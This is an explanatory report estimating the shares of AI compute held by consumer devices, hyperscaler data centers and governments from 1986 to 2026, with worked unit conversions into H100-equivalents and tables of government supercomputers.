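# How AI computing power is divided between consumer devices, large data centers and governments

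## How AI computing power is measured, and what it means to hold it

AI compute is the capacity of computer chips to do the arithmetic that AI models need. A handful of companies own very large data centers full of these chips, governments own some in supercomputers, and billions of people own a small one inside a phone or PC. Nobody has a full count, so researchers estimate each group's share from sales figures, company accounts and product specifications. Their estimates depend a good deal on which unit they use and what they mean by holding a chip.

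The division of computing power matters to anyone who relies on a personal agent, an AI system that acts for one person, for instance by handling their mail or disputing a bill. When the agent runs in a data center, the owner of the chips can raise the price, ration the service or withdraw it. Running the agent on the user's own phone avoids this, but the model must be small enough to run there.

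### What a chip does when a model runs

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To produce one token, the chip fetches the parameters from memory, then multiplies and adds with them to compute a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, and the chip repeats the process for the next token. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference.

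How fast a chip runs an AI model depends on its peak operations per second, its memory capacity (the model's parameters have to fit in memory) and its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read from memory per second. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, a data-center chip Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia's specifications list 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Its peak is about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

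Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte, so it takes up 8 gigabytes. Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 16 billion operations. An H100 at its peak can do these in about 8 millionths of a second, but reading the 8 gigabytes from memory takes 2.4 thousandths of a second, about 300 times as long. A chip that serves a single person therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and it could not generate more than about 420 tokens a second however fast its arithmetic was.

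Data centers get around limited memory bandwidth by serving many people at once. Reading the model's parameters once can produce the next token for dozens or hundreds of conversations, and the number of requests that share a reading is called the batch size. A phone has one user and usually a batch size of one, so bandwidth strongly limits what it can do. Bandwidth has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that operations per second double about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed increases about twentyfold in a decade and bandwidth a little over fivefold.

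When a chip reads a user's prompt, it processes many tokens together, and the bottleneck is arithmetic rather than memory, according to *Hardware*, a technical guide from Baseten, which sells inference. Arithmetic is usually the bottleneck in training too. Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, and it may involve thousands of chips processing an enormous body of text for weeks or months.

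The same chips can often run either training or inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. The year before, research and development took the larger share. Knowing the total computing power of a fleet of chips is therefore not enough to determine how much of it is used to answer users' questions.

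### TOPS, precision and sparsity

Makers of phone and PC chips advertise performance in TOPS (trillions of operations per second). The figure usually describes the neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip built for AI arithmetic. The data-center industry more often uses teraFLOPS, which counts operations on floating-point numbers instead of whole numbers. The two are close enough to compare when both are measured at the same number of bits.

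Readers can misjudge a chip's speed if they overlook the number of bits. Operations per second generally double with each halving of precision, as Baseten notes, so if a chip manages 20 TOPS on 16-bit numbers, its manufacturer can advertise the same chip at 40 TOPS on 8-bit numbers, and at 80 on 4-bit numbers if the chip supports them.

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 67 teraFLOPS for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulation often needs, 1,979 for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit numbers. An asterisk marks the 16-bit and 8-bit ratings because they assume sparsity, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighboring parameters are zero. Developers have to prune a model into that pattern, and most do not, so the "dense" ratings, which are half as high, are the better guide. They are about 990 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. The figure 1,979 is therefore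 both the sparse 16-bit rating and the dense 8-bit rating, and mistaking it for the dense 16-bit rating overstates the chip's speed by a factor of two.

An advertised figure can combine both effects. A graphics card sold as having 3,200 TOPS, measured on 4-bit numbers with sparsity, has 800 dense 8-bit TOPS. Published ratings for government supercomputers, by contrast, usually understate their AI computing power because they refer to 64-bit arithmetic. A machine full of H100s has a rating about 30 times lower in 64-bit arithmetic than in dense 8-bit arithmetic.

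### The H100-equivalent

To add up the computing power of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by those of one H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that do not support 8-bit numbers, it uses the 16-bit figure.

A phone chip rated at 40 TOPS is equal to 40 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.02 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's newer GB200 at 2.53 H100e per processor, equal to about 125 such phones. The table adds two data-center chips that cloud companies designed for themselves.

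| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit TOPS | H100e | Number of 40-TOPS phones with the same peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 40 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 | 32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | about 50 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 4,600 | 2.3 | about 115 |
| Nvidia GB200, per processor | about 5,000 | 2.53 | about 125 |

Small as 0.02 is, a billion such phones would on paper amount to 20 million H100e, and that is reason enough to count them.

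A serious weakness of the unit is that it measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI cautions that chips with the same H100e can differ in memory, bandwidth and software stability, and considers the conversion most accurate for training. The error can be large for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch index that includes memory and the communication between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates Nvidia's GB300 at roughly 25 times an H100 for running AI agents, although the GB300 performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations. Wiring also affects capacity, which is about 1.9 times higher per chip when Nvidia closely connects 72 chips of the same generation than when it connects eight.

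These ratios come from a model of one kind of workload and would differ for another, but they are large enough to matter for who can run agents. Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Totals in H100e therefore understate how fast data centers' lead in inference has grown.

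A phone is rated at 0.02 H100e, but it will seldom come near that limit when it generates text. It cannot read a model's parameters once to serve hundreds of users at the same time, and it has no fast link to other phones that would let them run a larger model together.

### Installed and effective capacity

All the figures so far describe installed capacity, which is what hardware could do if it always ran at its peak. Effective capacity is what it delivers, given idle time and the limits of memory, heat and power. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* quotes the analyst firm SemiAnalysis as saying that real workloads almost never reach the peak. It adds that a model tuned for one make of chip may leave much of another make's capacity unused.

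Even a direct measurement depends on how people use the machine. Nexithon Technologies reports the results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated about 48,900 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 tokens a second, and one request in ten took more than nine seconds to produce its first token. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second and hardly had to wait, but the total fell to about 800. Output from the same type of system therefore varied about sixtyfold, and which figure counts as its capacity depends on how much delay users will accept.

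Software and storage also affect the result. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the data-storage software company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius. Eight Nvidia chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour once they could fetch the earlier parts of a session from shared storage. Without shared storage, 60% of the work of reading prompts went into recomputing material the system had already processed. Both companies profit from this finding, which is a reason for some caution about the exact multiple, but the test ran for eight hours on real coding sessions.

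A phone that runs a model at full speed for half an hour a day delivers about 2% of its installed capacity, and less if heat or a low battery slows it down. Normally no one else uses the other 98%, whereas a cloud company can rent an idle chip to the next customer.

Published totals for data centers are close to the amount of computing power installed, and sometimes slightly exceed it. Epoch AI counts most chips when the manufacturer books the revenue, but a chip may not be put into use until weeks or months after delivery.

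### Owning, using and having access

OpenAI is one of the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models. By Epoch's median estimate, it could use about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it owned very little of that. Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026, own the chips and rent them to OpenAI, reportedly mostly under long contracts. OpenAI uses the chips, meaning it decides whether they train a new model or serve its products. A person with a ChatGPT account has access, meaning they can send requests within limits OpenAI sets but have no say in what else the chips do.

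Some chips are hard to classify this way. Microsoft also uses chips to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own rented fleet. OpenAI may be unable to divert those chips to research, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them. Epoch believes its estimate for OpenAI probably excludes them, but acknowledges that the question is debatable.

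The computing power of labs inside larger companies is hard to measure for a different reason. Google owns a huge stock of chips, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says that much of it is not available to Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other business. Anthropic, another frontier lab, is one of the firms that rent from Google, so adding the labs' totals to the cloud companies' totals counts the same chips twice.

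### The holders

The largest owners of data centers are called hyperscalers, which in this report means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes over 70% of global AI compute to these five companies. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, called "neoclouds", buy chips to rent them out, sometimes to hyperscalers. In this comparison, frontier labs are mainly users of compute.

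Governments own supercomputers and can rent cloud capacity, but their computing power is hard to identify in the data. Epoch AI's category for China covers companies based there and does not imply government ownership. It has no category for governments, so machines that other states own would fall under "Other", along with those of every buyer too small or obscure to list.

Consumers also hold computing power, in phones, PCs and gaming graphics cards. A gaming card is similar to a data-center chip and can do far more arithmetic than a phone, but far fewer people have one. Epoch AI's ownership figures include none of this hardware. They cover data-center chips from Nvidia and AMD, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and Huawei's AI chips. Epoch considers these chips together to be the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. The hyperscalers' 70% is therefore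 a share of data-center compute, and consumer devices need a separate estimate.

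## 1986 to early 2023: most computing power was in consumer devices

The most detailed count of the world's computing power, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011), covers 1986 to 2007. It tracks 60 kinds of technology, from vinyl records to mobile phones, and estimates how much information people could store, send and process with them. Hilbert later updated the figures for storage and telecommunications but not for computing, so estimates of computing power after 2007 rely on much rougher methods.

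### How Hilbert and López counted

For each type of machine, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices in existence by the performance of a typical device, then added up the results. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, including United Nations statistics, lists of supercomputers and manufacturers' specifications, and interpolated to fill in missing years. They measured computing power in instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers.

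They chose this unit because the available statistics used it. There is no accepted theory of how to measure a computer's performance, and they call the basis for their computing estimates "less solid" than that for storage and communication.

The main count covers general-purpose computers, which users can direct to any task: PCs, game consoles, phones, servers and mainframes, supercomputers and pocket calculators. Together these could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, up from 3.0 × 10^14 in 1986, which is growth of 61% a year. The article's abstract gives the growth per person, which was lower because world population also grew: 58% a year, or doubling about every 18 months.

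Most of the growth in computing power came from faster machines. Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by…*, calculated that the number of general-purpose computers rose by 8% a year and their average performance by 49%. Total capacity grew fastest between 1993 and 2000, at 82% a year.

### Who had the capacity, and who used it

In 1986 pocket calculators made up 41% of general-purpose computing capacity. By 2000 PCs made up 86%. Their share then fell to 66% in 2007, as game consoles reached 25% and phones 6%. Consoles were by then powerful enough that scientists sometimes linked them to use instead of a supercomputer. Supercomputers, the category that comes closest to measuring governments' share, stayed below 0.5% throughout.

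These shares describe installed capacity, not use. Science News' *The numbers prove it* reported that calculators "crunched" 41% of all instructions in 1986, but that was their share of capacity, and most calculators were switched off for most of the year. Hilbert and López also estimated shares weighted by the hours people used each machine. By that measure, servers and mainframes had 89% of the world's computing in 1986, and calculators had very little. Personal devices took the lead in use only later, as PCs spread.

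*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) compares the two measures for 2007.

| General-purpose computers, 2007 | Share of installed capacity | Share of effective capacity |
|---|---|---|
| PCs | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Phones and handheld organizers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
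| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

Naik, who compiled notes on the world's computing in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives supercomputers 0.03% of computing capacity and calculators 0.3%. The two figures must be the other way round. Supercomputers supplied 4% of the computing people used in 2007. People used roughly 9% of all capacity that year, so machines with 0.03% of capacity could have supplied at most about 0.3% of use, even running nonstop.

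Shared machines had a larger share of the computing actually used than of capacity, because they ran for more hours. Servers had 3% of the world's capacity and ran about a third of the time, so they used about 1% of that capacity. This was 11% of all computing used, because most capacity sat idle. The same calculation implies that people used their PCs about 7% of the time, or less than two hours a day, while supercomputers ran around the clock. Phones also had a larger share of use than of capacity, because their owners reported using them for longer than PCs.

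Even so, PCs, consoles and phones made up 85% of effective capacity in 2007. The consumer share may have been smaller, for two reasons. Hilbert and López classified machines by type, not by owner, so the PCs include those in offices. They also counted each hour of use in full, even if the processor was nearly idle, as it is when someone reads a web page. They acknowledge that this favors phones over supercomputers, which are heavily used whenever they are on. Naik cites an estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that home computers use only 0.1% to 1% of their capacity, well below the 7% calculated from hours of use.

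### Graphics chips and the other 97%

General-purpose computers accounted for 3% of the computing power that Hilbert and López counted in 2007, down from 41% in 1986. The rest was in chips with a fixed job inside another device. In 1986 these were mostly microcontrollers, which run things like microwave ovens and cars. By 2007 graphics processors, or GPUs, made up 97% of the computing power of these chips, or about 94% of the world's total of roughly 2 × 10^20 instructions per second.

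Hilbert and López put GPUs in the fixed-job group because their job at the time was to draw images on a screen. GPUs do this by carrying out many simple calculations at once, which AI models also require, and Nvidia's data-center chips descend from them. The 94% is therefore more relevant to a history of AI compute than the 3%. In 2007 that computing power was overwhelmingly in PCs, on a separate graphics card or built in.

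The count of fixed-job chips is also the least reliable part of the inventory. Hilbert and López describe it as the least complete, and note that the performance of such chips is often hard to express in instructions per second. They wanted only to show that these chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers. The gap is about thirtyfold, so that conclusion would hold even with a large error, but the total itself might be far off.

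### Two attempts to extend the count

In his notes, Naik extrapolated from the 2007 figures. He guessed that in 2014 all the world's computers, running at full capacity, could perform 10^22 to 10^24 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and that people used about a hundredth of that. The low end is close to the old trend. The computing power of fixed-job chips had been growing by 86% a year, and seven more years at that rate would have brought the total to about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

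Naik also made an early estimate of Google's computing power: about 10^17 FLOP/s, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the world's general-purpose computing. Elsewhere in the same notes, he gives Google 0.1% to 3% of the world's computation, so the estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more. In both cases, Google had a very small share, even though it was one of the largest owners of data centers.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, noticed that Naik's total could not be right. Computing hardware cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, so at Naik's growth rates the world's computers would have been worth 40% to 4,000% of global wealth (Grace 2016).

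AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* based its estimate on hardware spending instead. People spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, that buys 1 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If hardware lasts three years, the world would have had three times as much, or 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. AI Impacts thought the true figure was probably lower, perhaps by as much as a factor of four, because spending had been rising and not everyone buys the cheapest hardware. That would have put the low end at 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than Hilbert and López had found for 2007. The world's computing capacity was unlikely to have fallen since then, so AI Impacts raised the low end to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

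If the new range was right, computing power had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007. In the two decades before that, it had grown by 61% a year for general-purpose computers and 86% a year for fixed-job chips. Grace could not explain the slowdown, but AI Impacts suggested that hardware prices might have begun falling more slowly or that people might have cut their spending.

Some of the slowdown may result from how the units were converted. The comparison is based on counting one instruction as one floating-point operation, and it starts from the 2007 figure for GPUs, which was the hardest to convert. If that figure was too high, growth after 2007 would look slower than it was. AI Impacts conceded that Hilbert and López might have overestimated, and has since marked its own page as out of date.

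### All the GPUs in early 2023

AI Impacts tried again with *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). TPUs are the AI chips that Google designs for itself. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much buyers spent on GPUs each year, using market reports from consulting firms.
2. Multiply each year's spending by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year, measured on 32-bit numbers.
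3. Remove the GPUs that have since failed, assuming an average life of six years.
4. Add Google's TPUs, based on the one data center whose capacity Google had published.

The result was 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21. TPUs contributed less than 1%. The low figure assumes that GPUs last three years and that buyers paid the higher prices of machine-learning GPUs. The high figure assumes the best prices and that every GPU sold since 2010 still works. All three figures are peak ratings.

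The central estimate is about 20 times higher than Hilbert and López's figure for GPUs in 2007, or a little over 20% growth a year. So the slow growth is still unexplained, and the units are still in doubt.

AI Impacts gave only a combined total for consumers and data centers, but Epoch AI has estimated the data-center part for the same quarter. Epoch took Nvidia's data-center revenue, which excludes gaming cards, and used a list of known AI clusters to infer which chips Nvidia had sold. Its figures for the first quarter of 2023 add up to 9.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about one million H100-equivalents. Chips of the H100's generation made up only 3% of that. Most of the rest was the previous generation, mainly the A100.

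Subtracting Epoch's figure and the TPUs from AI Impacts' total leaves 2.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 75%, outside these data centers. This calculation mixes two precisions, because Epoch rates chips on 16-bit numbers and AI Impacts, like Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), rates GPUs on 32-bit numbers. A chip's 16-bit rating is usually double its 32-bit rating, but the ratio is much larger for data-center chips. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and 19.5 on 32-bit numbers, a ratio of 16. For the older V100 the ratio is about 8.

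One way to correct for this is to rate the data centers at 32 bits, which cuts Epoch's figure from 9.7 × 10^20 to about 0.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s and raises the share outside data centers to 98%. But AI models seldom need 32-bit arithmetic, so it is fairer to leave the data centers at 16 bits. Including TPUs, they then have 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and everything else has 3.88 × 10^21, or 80% of the total. This estimate is cautious because it leaves consumer GPUs at their 32-bit rating, although many gaming cards are also faster at 16 bits.

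| AI Impacts' total | Share outside data centers, by plain subtraction | All chips at 32 bits | Data centers at 16 bits, other GPUs at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 1.41 × 10^21 | 30% | 95% | 58% |
| Central, 3.98 × 10^21 | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| High, 7.77 × 10^21 | 87% | 98% | 88% |

Once the precisions are handled consistently, consumer hardware comes out ahead in every row, but several problems could change the size of the lead:

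- **The market reports.** They are behind paywalls, and AI Impacts could not fully check what they cover. A sample suggested that they include the graphics built into devices such as Apple's. If they cover only separate graphics cards, the total is too low and so is the consumer share.
- **Other owners.** Epoch's figure covers only Nvidia's data-center sales. The remainder therefore includes AMD's data-center chips, some of them in government supercomputers, as well as professional workstations and the gaming cards that cryptocurrency miners bought.
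- **TPUs.** AI Impacts guessed at their number from a single data center. Epoch thinks that TPUs may provide about as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. If that was already true in early 2023, the 80% falls to 67%, and the 58% in the low case falls to 41%.
- **Epoch's own method.** The known clusters account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-center sales, and Epoch assumes that the other buyers chose a similar mix of chips.

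Consumer devices seem to have held two thirds to nine tenths of installed GPU capacity in early 2023. Their share of the capacity in use may have been much smaller. In 2007, people used their PCs 7% of the time and companies used their servers a third of the time. If those rates also applied to GPUs in consumer devices and data centers, an 80% consumer share of installed capacity would be about a 45% share of the capacity in use. The rates are old and weren't measured on GPUs, but they suggest that data centers may already have been doing more of the actual work.

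## 2019 to 2026: companies overtake governments, and governments respond

In 2019 the largest machines that could train AI models were government supercomputers. The biggest was Summit, which the US Department of Energy ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for scientific research. By March 2025 the largest was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI and had over 50 times Summit's computing power. Governments have since bought and rented more machines, and have used the law to control chips and models that companies own.

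### How Pilz and colleagues counted AI supercomputers

For decades the TOP500 was the standard list of large computers. It ranks them by how fast they solve linear equations in a test called Linpack. The list is a poor guide to AI compute because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and participation is voluntary. Cloud companies have little reason to tie up a valuable machine for the test, and Chinese owners stopped submitting results in 2022.

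Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They counted a system if it used AI chips, was on a single campus and, when it started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's largest AI supercomputer at the time. They ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results. They then checked each candidate by hand and added machines from the TOP500 and other lists.

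This produced 825 entries. Removing planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful cases left 470 machines for the ownership calculations. A machine counted as private if a company owned it and as public if a government or university did. A third class covers machines with both kinds of owner and private projects that got over a quarter of their money from a government.

The public share of computing power fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The leading private machines grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Over six years, that difference makes the leading private machines about eight times larger relative to the public ones. In March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the computing power of Colossus.

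The gap has probably widened a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in 2026 that the computing power of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Colossus opened with about 100,000 H100s. If that pace held until November 2026, the largest site would have the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, and El Capitan would have about 3% as much computing power.

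### Why the true public share is lower than 15%

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compared their totals with estimates of chip sales and of how many chips large companies own. The dataset has 43% of Meta's computing power, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It includes less than 4% of Google's TPUs. With so much missing, adding one large machine can noticeably change the shares calculated from the dataset.

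The data are also more likely to omit company machines than government ones, because governments usually announce theirs and companies often don't disclose theirs. Pilz and colleagues say their data may therefore understate the shift to private ownership.

A rough calculation suggests that public machines had 1.5% to 6% of the world's capacity, compared with 15% of the dataset's. The American machines in the dataset had 850,000 H100e in March 2025, about three quarters of the total, so the whole dataset had about 1.1 million. Public machines had 15% of that, or about 170,000. If the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, the world had 5.5 to 11 million H100e. The public share was then 1.5% to 3% if the researchers found every public machine, or 3% to 6% if they found only half.

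The direction of the change in ownership is much more certain than the percentages. The shift is large and appears across the whole dataset, and the dataset's bias toward public machines makes it look smaller than it was.

### Why companies pulled ahead

Pilz and colleagues attribute this shift mostly to money. Governments built supercomputers for science, usually a few at a time and on slowly rising budgets. In the early 2020s, companies found that they could sell what AI models produced, starting with products such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. This attracted investment that paid for larger machines and better models, and those brought in more users and investment.

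Colossus's hardware cost an estimated $7 billion or so, compared with $600 million each for El Capitan and Frontier, the most expensive government machines. Companies also needed many more machines than governments did. A national laboratory's scientists can share one supercomputer, but a company with millions of customers needs dozens of sites to answer their requests.

Pilz and colleagues worried about two consequences. Academic researchers can rent chips from cloud companies, but renting more than a few thousand is often too expensive, so they work with smaller models. Governments also know less about the computing power in their own countries, because its owners publish little. Pilz and colleagues suggested that governments could require companies to report their largest machines and their total capacity.

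### What governments were running in late 2026

The TOP500 list of November 2026 still consists mostly of scientific machines, and governments own those at the top. According to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), China's LineShine is first, followed by three US Department of Energy machines (El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora) and Germany's JUPITER. The United States has 163 machines on the list and China has 18.

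Only 27 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. Weng (翁, 2026) explains in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that demand for AI chips was at a record high, but most of the new hardware went to AI data centers that never appear on the list. The combined Linpack score of all 500 machines rose just 4.4% in six months.

**United States.** The government's main response is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up AI and scientific research using the supercomputers of national laboratories and companies. Its leaders announced a $5 billion start in July 2026 (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The mission's first supercomputer, Lux at Oak Ridge, went live only in November (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*).

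Lux uses AMD's MI355X chips and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. It entered the TOP500 in 14th place, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). The machine in 12th place scored 343 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), so Lux must have scored less. If the test used the whole machine, this suggests that Lux has fewer than about 7,500 chips, or 19,000 H100e.

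Two much-publicized systems for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois are harder to classify. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promised 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a system called Equinox and 100,000 in another called Solstice. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, Equinox would have 25,000 H100e and Solstice 250,000. Solstice would be more than five times as large as El Capitan.

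IT Pro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gave a delivery date of the first half of 2026 for Equinox and no date for Solstice. But if Lux was the first Genesis Mission machine to go live, Equinox was presumably not yet running in mid-November. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, found it unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be installed.

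Pilz and colleagues count universities as public owners in their dataset. The University of Texas at Austin opened a new machine, Horizon, to early users in November 2026 with money from the National Science Foundation, according to *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026). The plan was for Horizon to have about 4,000 Blackwell chips, or 10,000 H100e.

**Europe.** The European Union and Germany paid for JUPITER through EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body. The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with the same 8-bit rating as an H100. EuroHPC has also ordered a €387 million machine called LUMI-AI. Its lead contractor is Bull, which the French government recently took back into state ownership (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The EU's "AI gigafactories" are still at the planning stage. They would have about 100,000 chips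 each, with companies sharing the cost.

Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GH200 chips, is the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power for researchers. The British government wants the pool to reach 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. It rates Isambard-AI at 21 exaflops, based on 8-bit numbers and sparsity. If the target is measured the same way, it equals roughly 106,000 H100e, less than half of what Solstice would have.

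The LineShine supercomputer, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, has no GPUs because US export controls prevented the center from buying American ones. It uses about 45,000 Chinese-designed general-purpose processors instead. Its arrival in June 2026 ended years of Chinese absence from the list of fastest supercomputers (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*). Other Chinese capacity is hard to assign to an owner. Pilz and colleagues found that announcements often leave out the number and type of chips, and that some give one total for a zone with several separate data centers.

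South Korea's Hangang, also built from GH200 chips, entered the November list in 12th place. Japan's national institute for industrial science has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips in a machine called ABCI 3.0. India's government instead pays part of the cost when startups and researchers rent chips from private companies. By the end of 2025 the program offered about 38,000 GPUs, few of which the state owned.

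The Gulf states have announced the largest projects. HUMAIN, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned a first phase of 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or 45,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, would have 2.5 million H100 equivalents when completed in 2029. The date and capacity are rough guesses based on the planned power supply. OpenAI would be the main user, so the finished site would not necessarily give the Emirati government that much computing power.

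### Military and intelligence computing

El Capitan is also the best-known military machine. It belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, which uses it to simulate those weapons. The agency plans two more machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

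Military and intelligence agencies also rent computing power from companies. In 2022 the US Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. That figure is a limit on total spending for all kinds of cloud services, and doesn't measure how many AI chips the department uses. The number of chips that American intelligence agencies own is not public, and even less is known about how many the Chinese military owns.

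Secrecy probably does not distort estimates of the world total much, because Epoch AI works from chip makers' revenue, which includes sales to secret buyers. But it could make the estimate of what governments own too low.

### How much governments own

Converting these machines' ratings to H100e takes some guesswork. El Capitan had 22% of the performance of Colossus, which had 200,000 H100-class chips, so I put it at 44,000 H100e. Pilz and colleagues give 14,566 H100e for Frontier, based on 16-bit ratings. The usual 8-bit unit halves that to about 7,300, because an H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while Frontier's chips run no faster.

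Aurora's AI computing power is the most uncertain among the American machines. Intel's peak 8-bit rating for Aurora's 63,744 chips would give it about 54,000 H100e, more than El Capitan, yet Pilz and colleagues call El Capitan the largest public machine. If Aurora had the same ratio of AI computing power to Linpack score as El Capitan, it would have 24,000 H100e.

The best comparison for LineShine is Japan's Fugaku, which also has no GPUs. The number of 8-bit operations Fugaku can perform per second is about ten times its Linpack score. If the same ratio holds for LineShine, it has about 11,000 H100e, a quarter of El Capitan's total, even though LineShine's Linpack score is 21% higher. This estimate could be far off, because LineShine's Chinese processors may be better or worse at 8-bit arithmetic than Fugaku's. Hangang's figure assumes the same Linpack score per chip as JUPITER.

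| Machine | Country | Basis of the estimate | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | United States | 22% of Colossus | 44,000 |
| Aurora | United States | Linpack score (low), Intel's rating (high) | 24,000–54,000 |
| JUPITER | Germany | About 24,000 GH200 | 24,000 |
| LineShine | China | Linpack score and Fugaku's ratio | 11,000 |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 GH200 | 10,800 |
| Hangang | South Korea | Linpack score and JUPITER's ratio | 8,200 |
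| Frontier | United States | 16-bit rating | 7,300 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan | 6,128 H200 | 6,100 |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 GH200 | 5,400 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 8-bit rating | 2,200 |
| **Total** | | | **143,000–173,000** |

The table leaves out many smaller and older machines. To include them, we can add the large public machines opened since March 2025 (JUPITER, LineShine, Hangang, Horizon and Lux) to the 170,000 H100e of public machines in that month's dataset, for a total of about 240,000 H100e.

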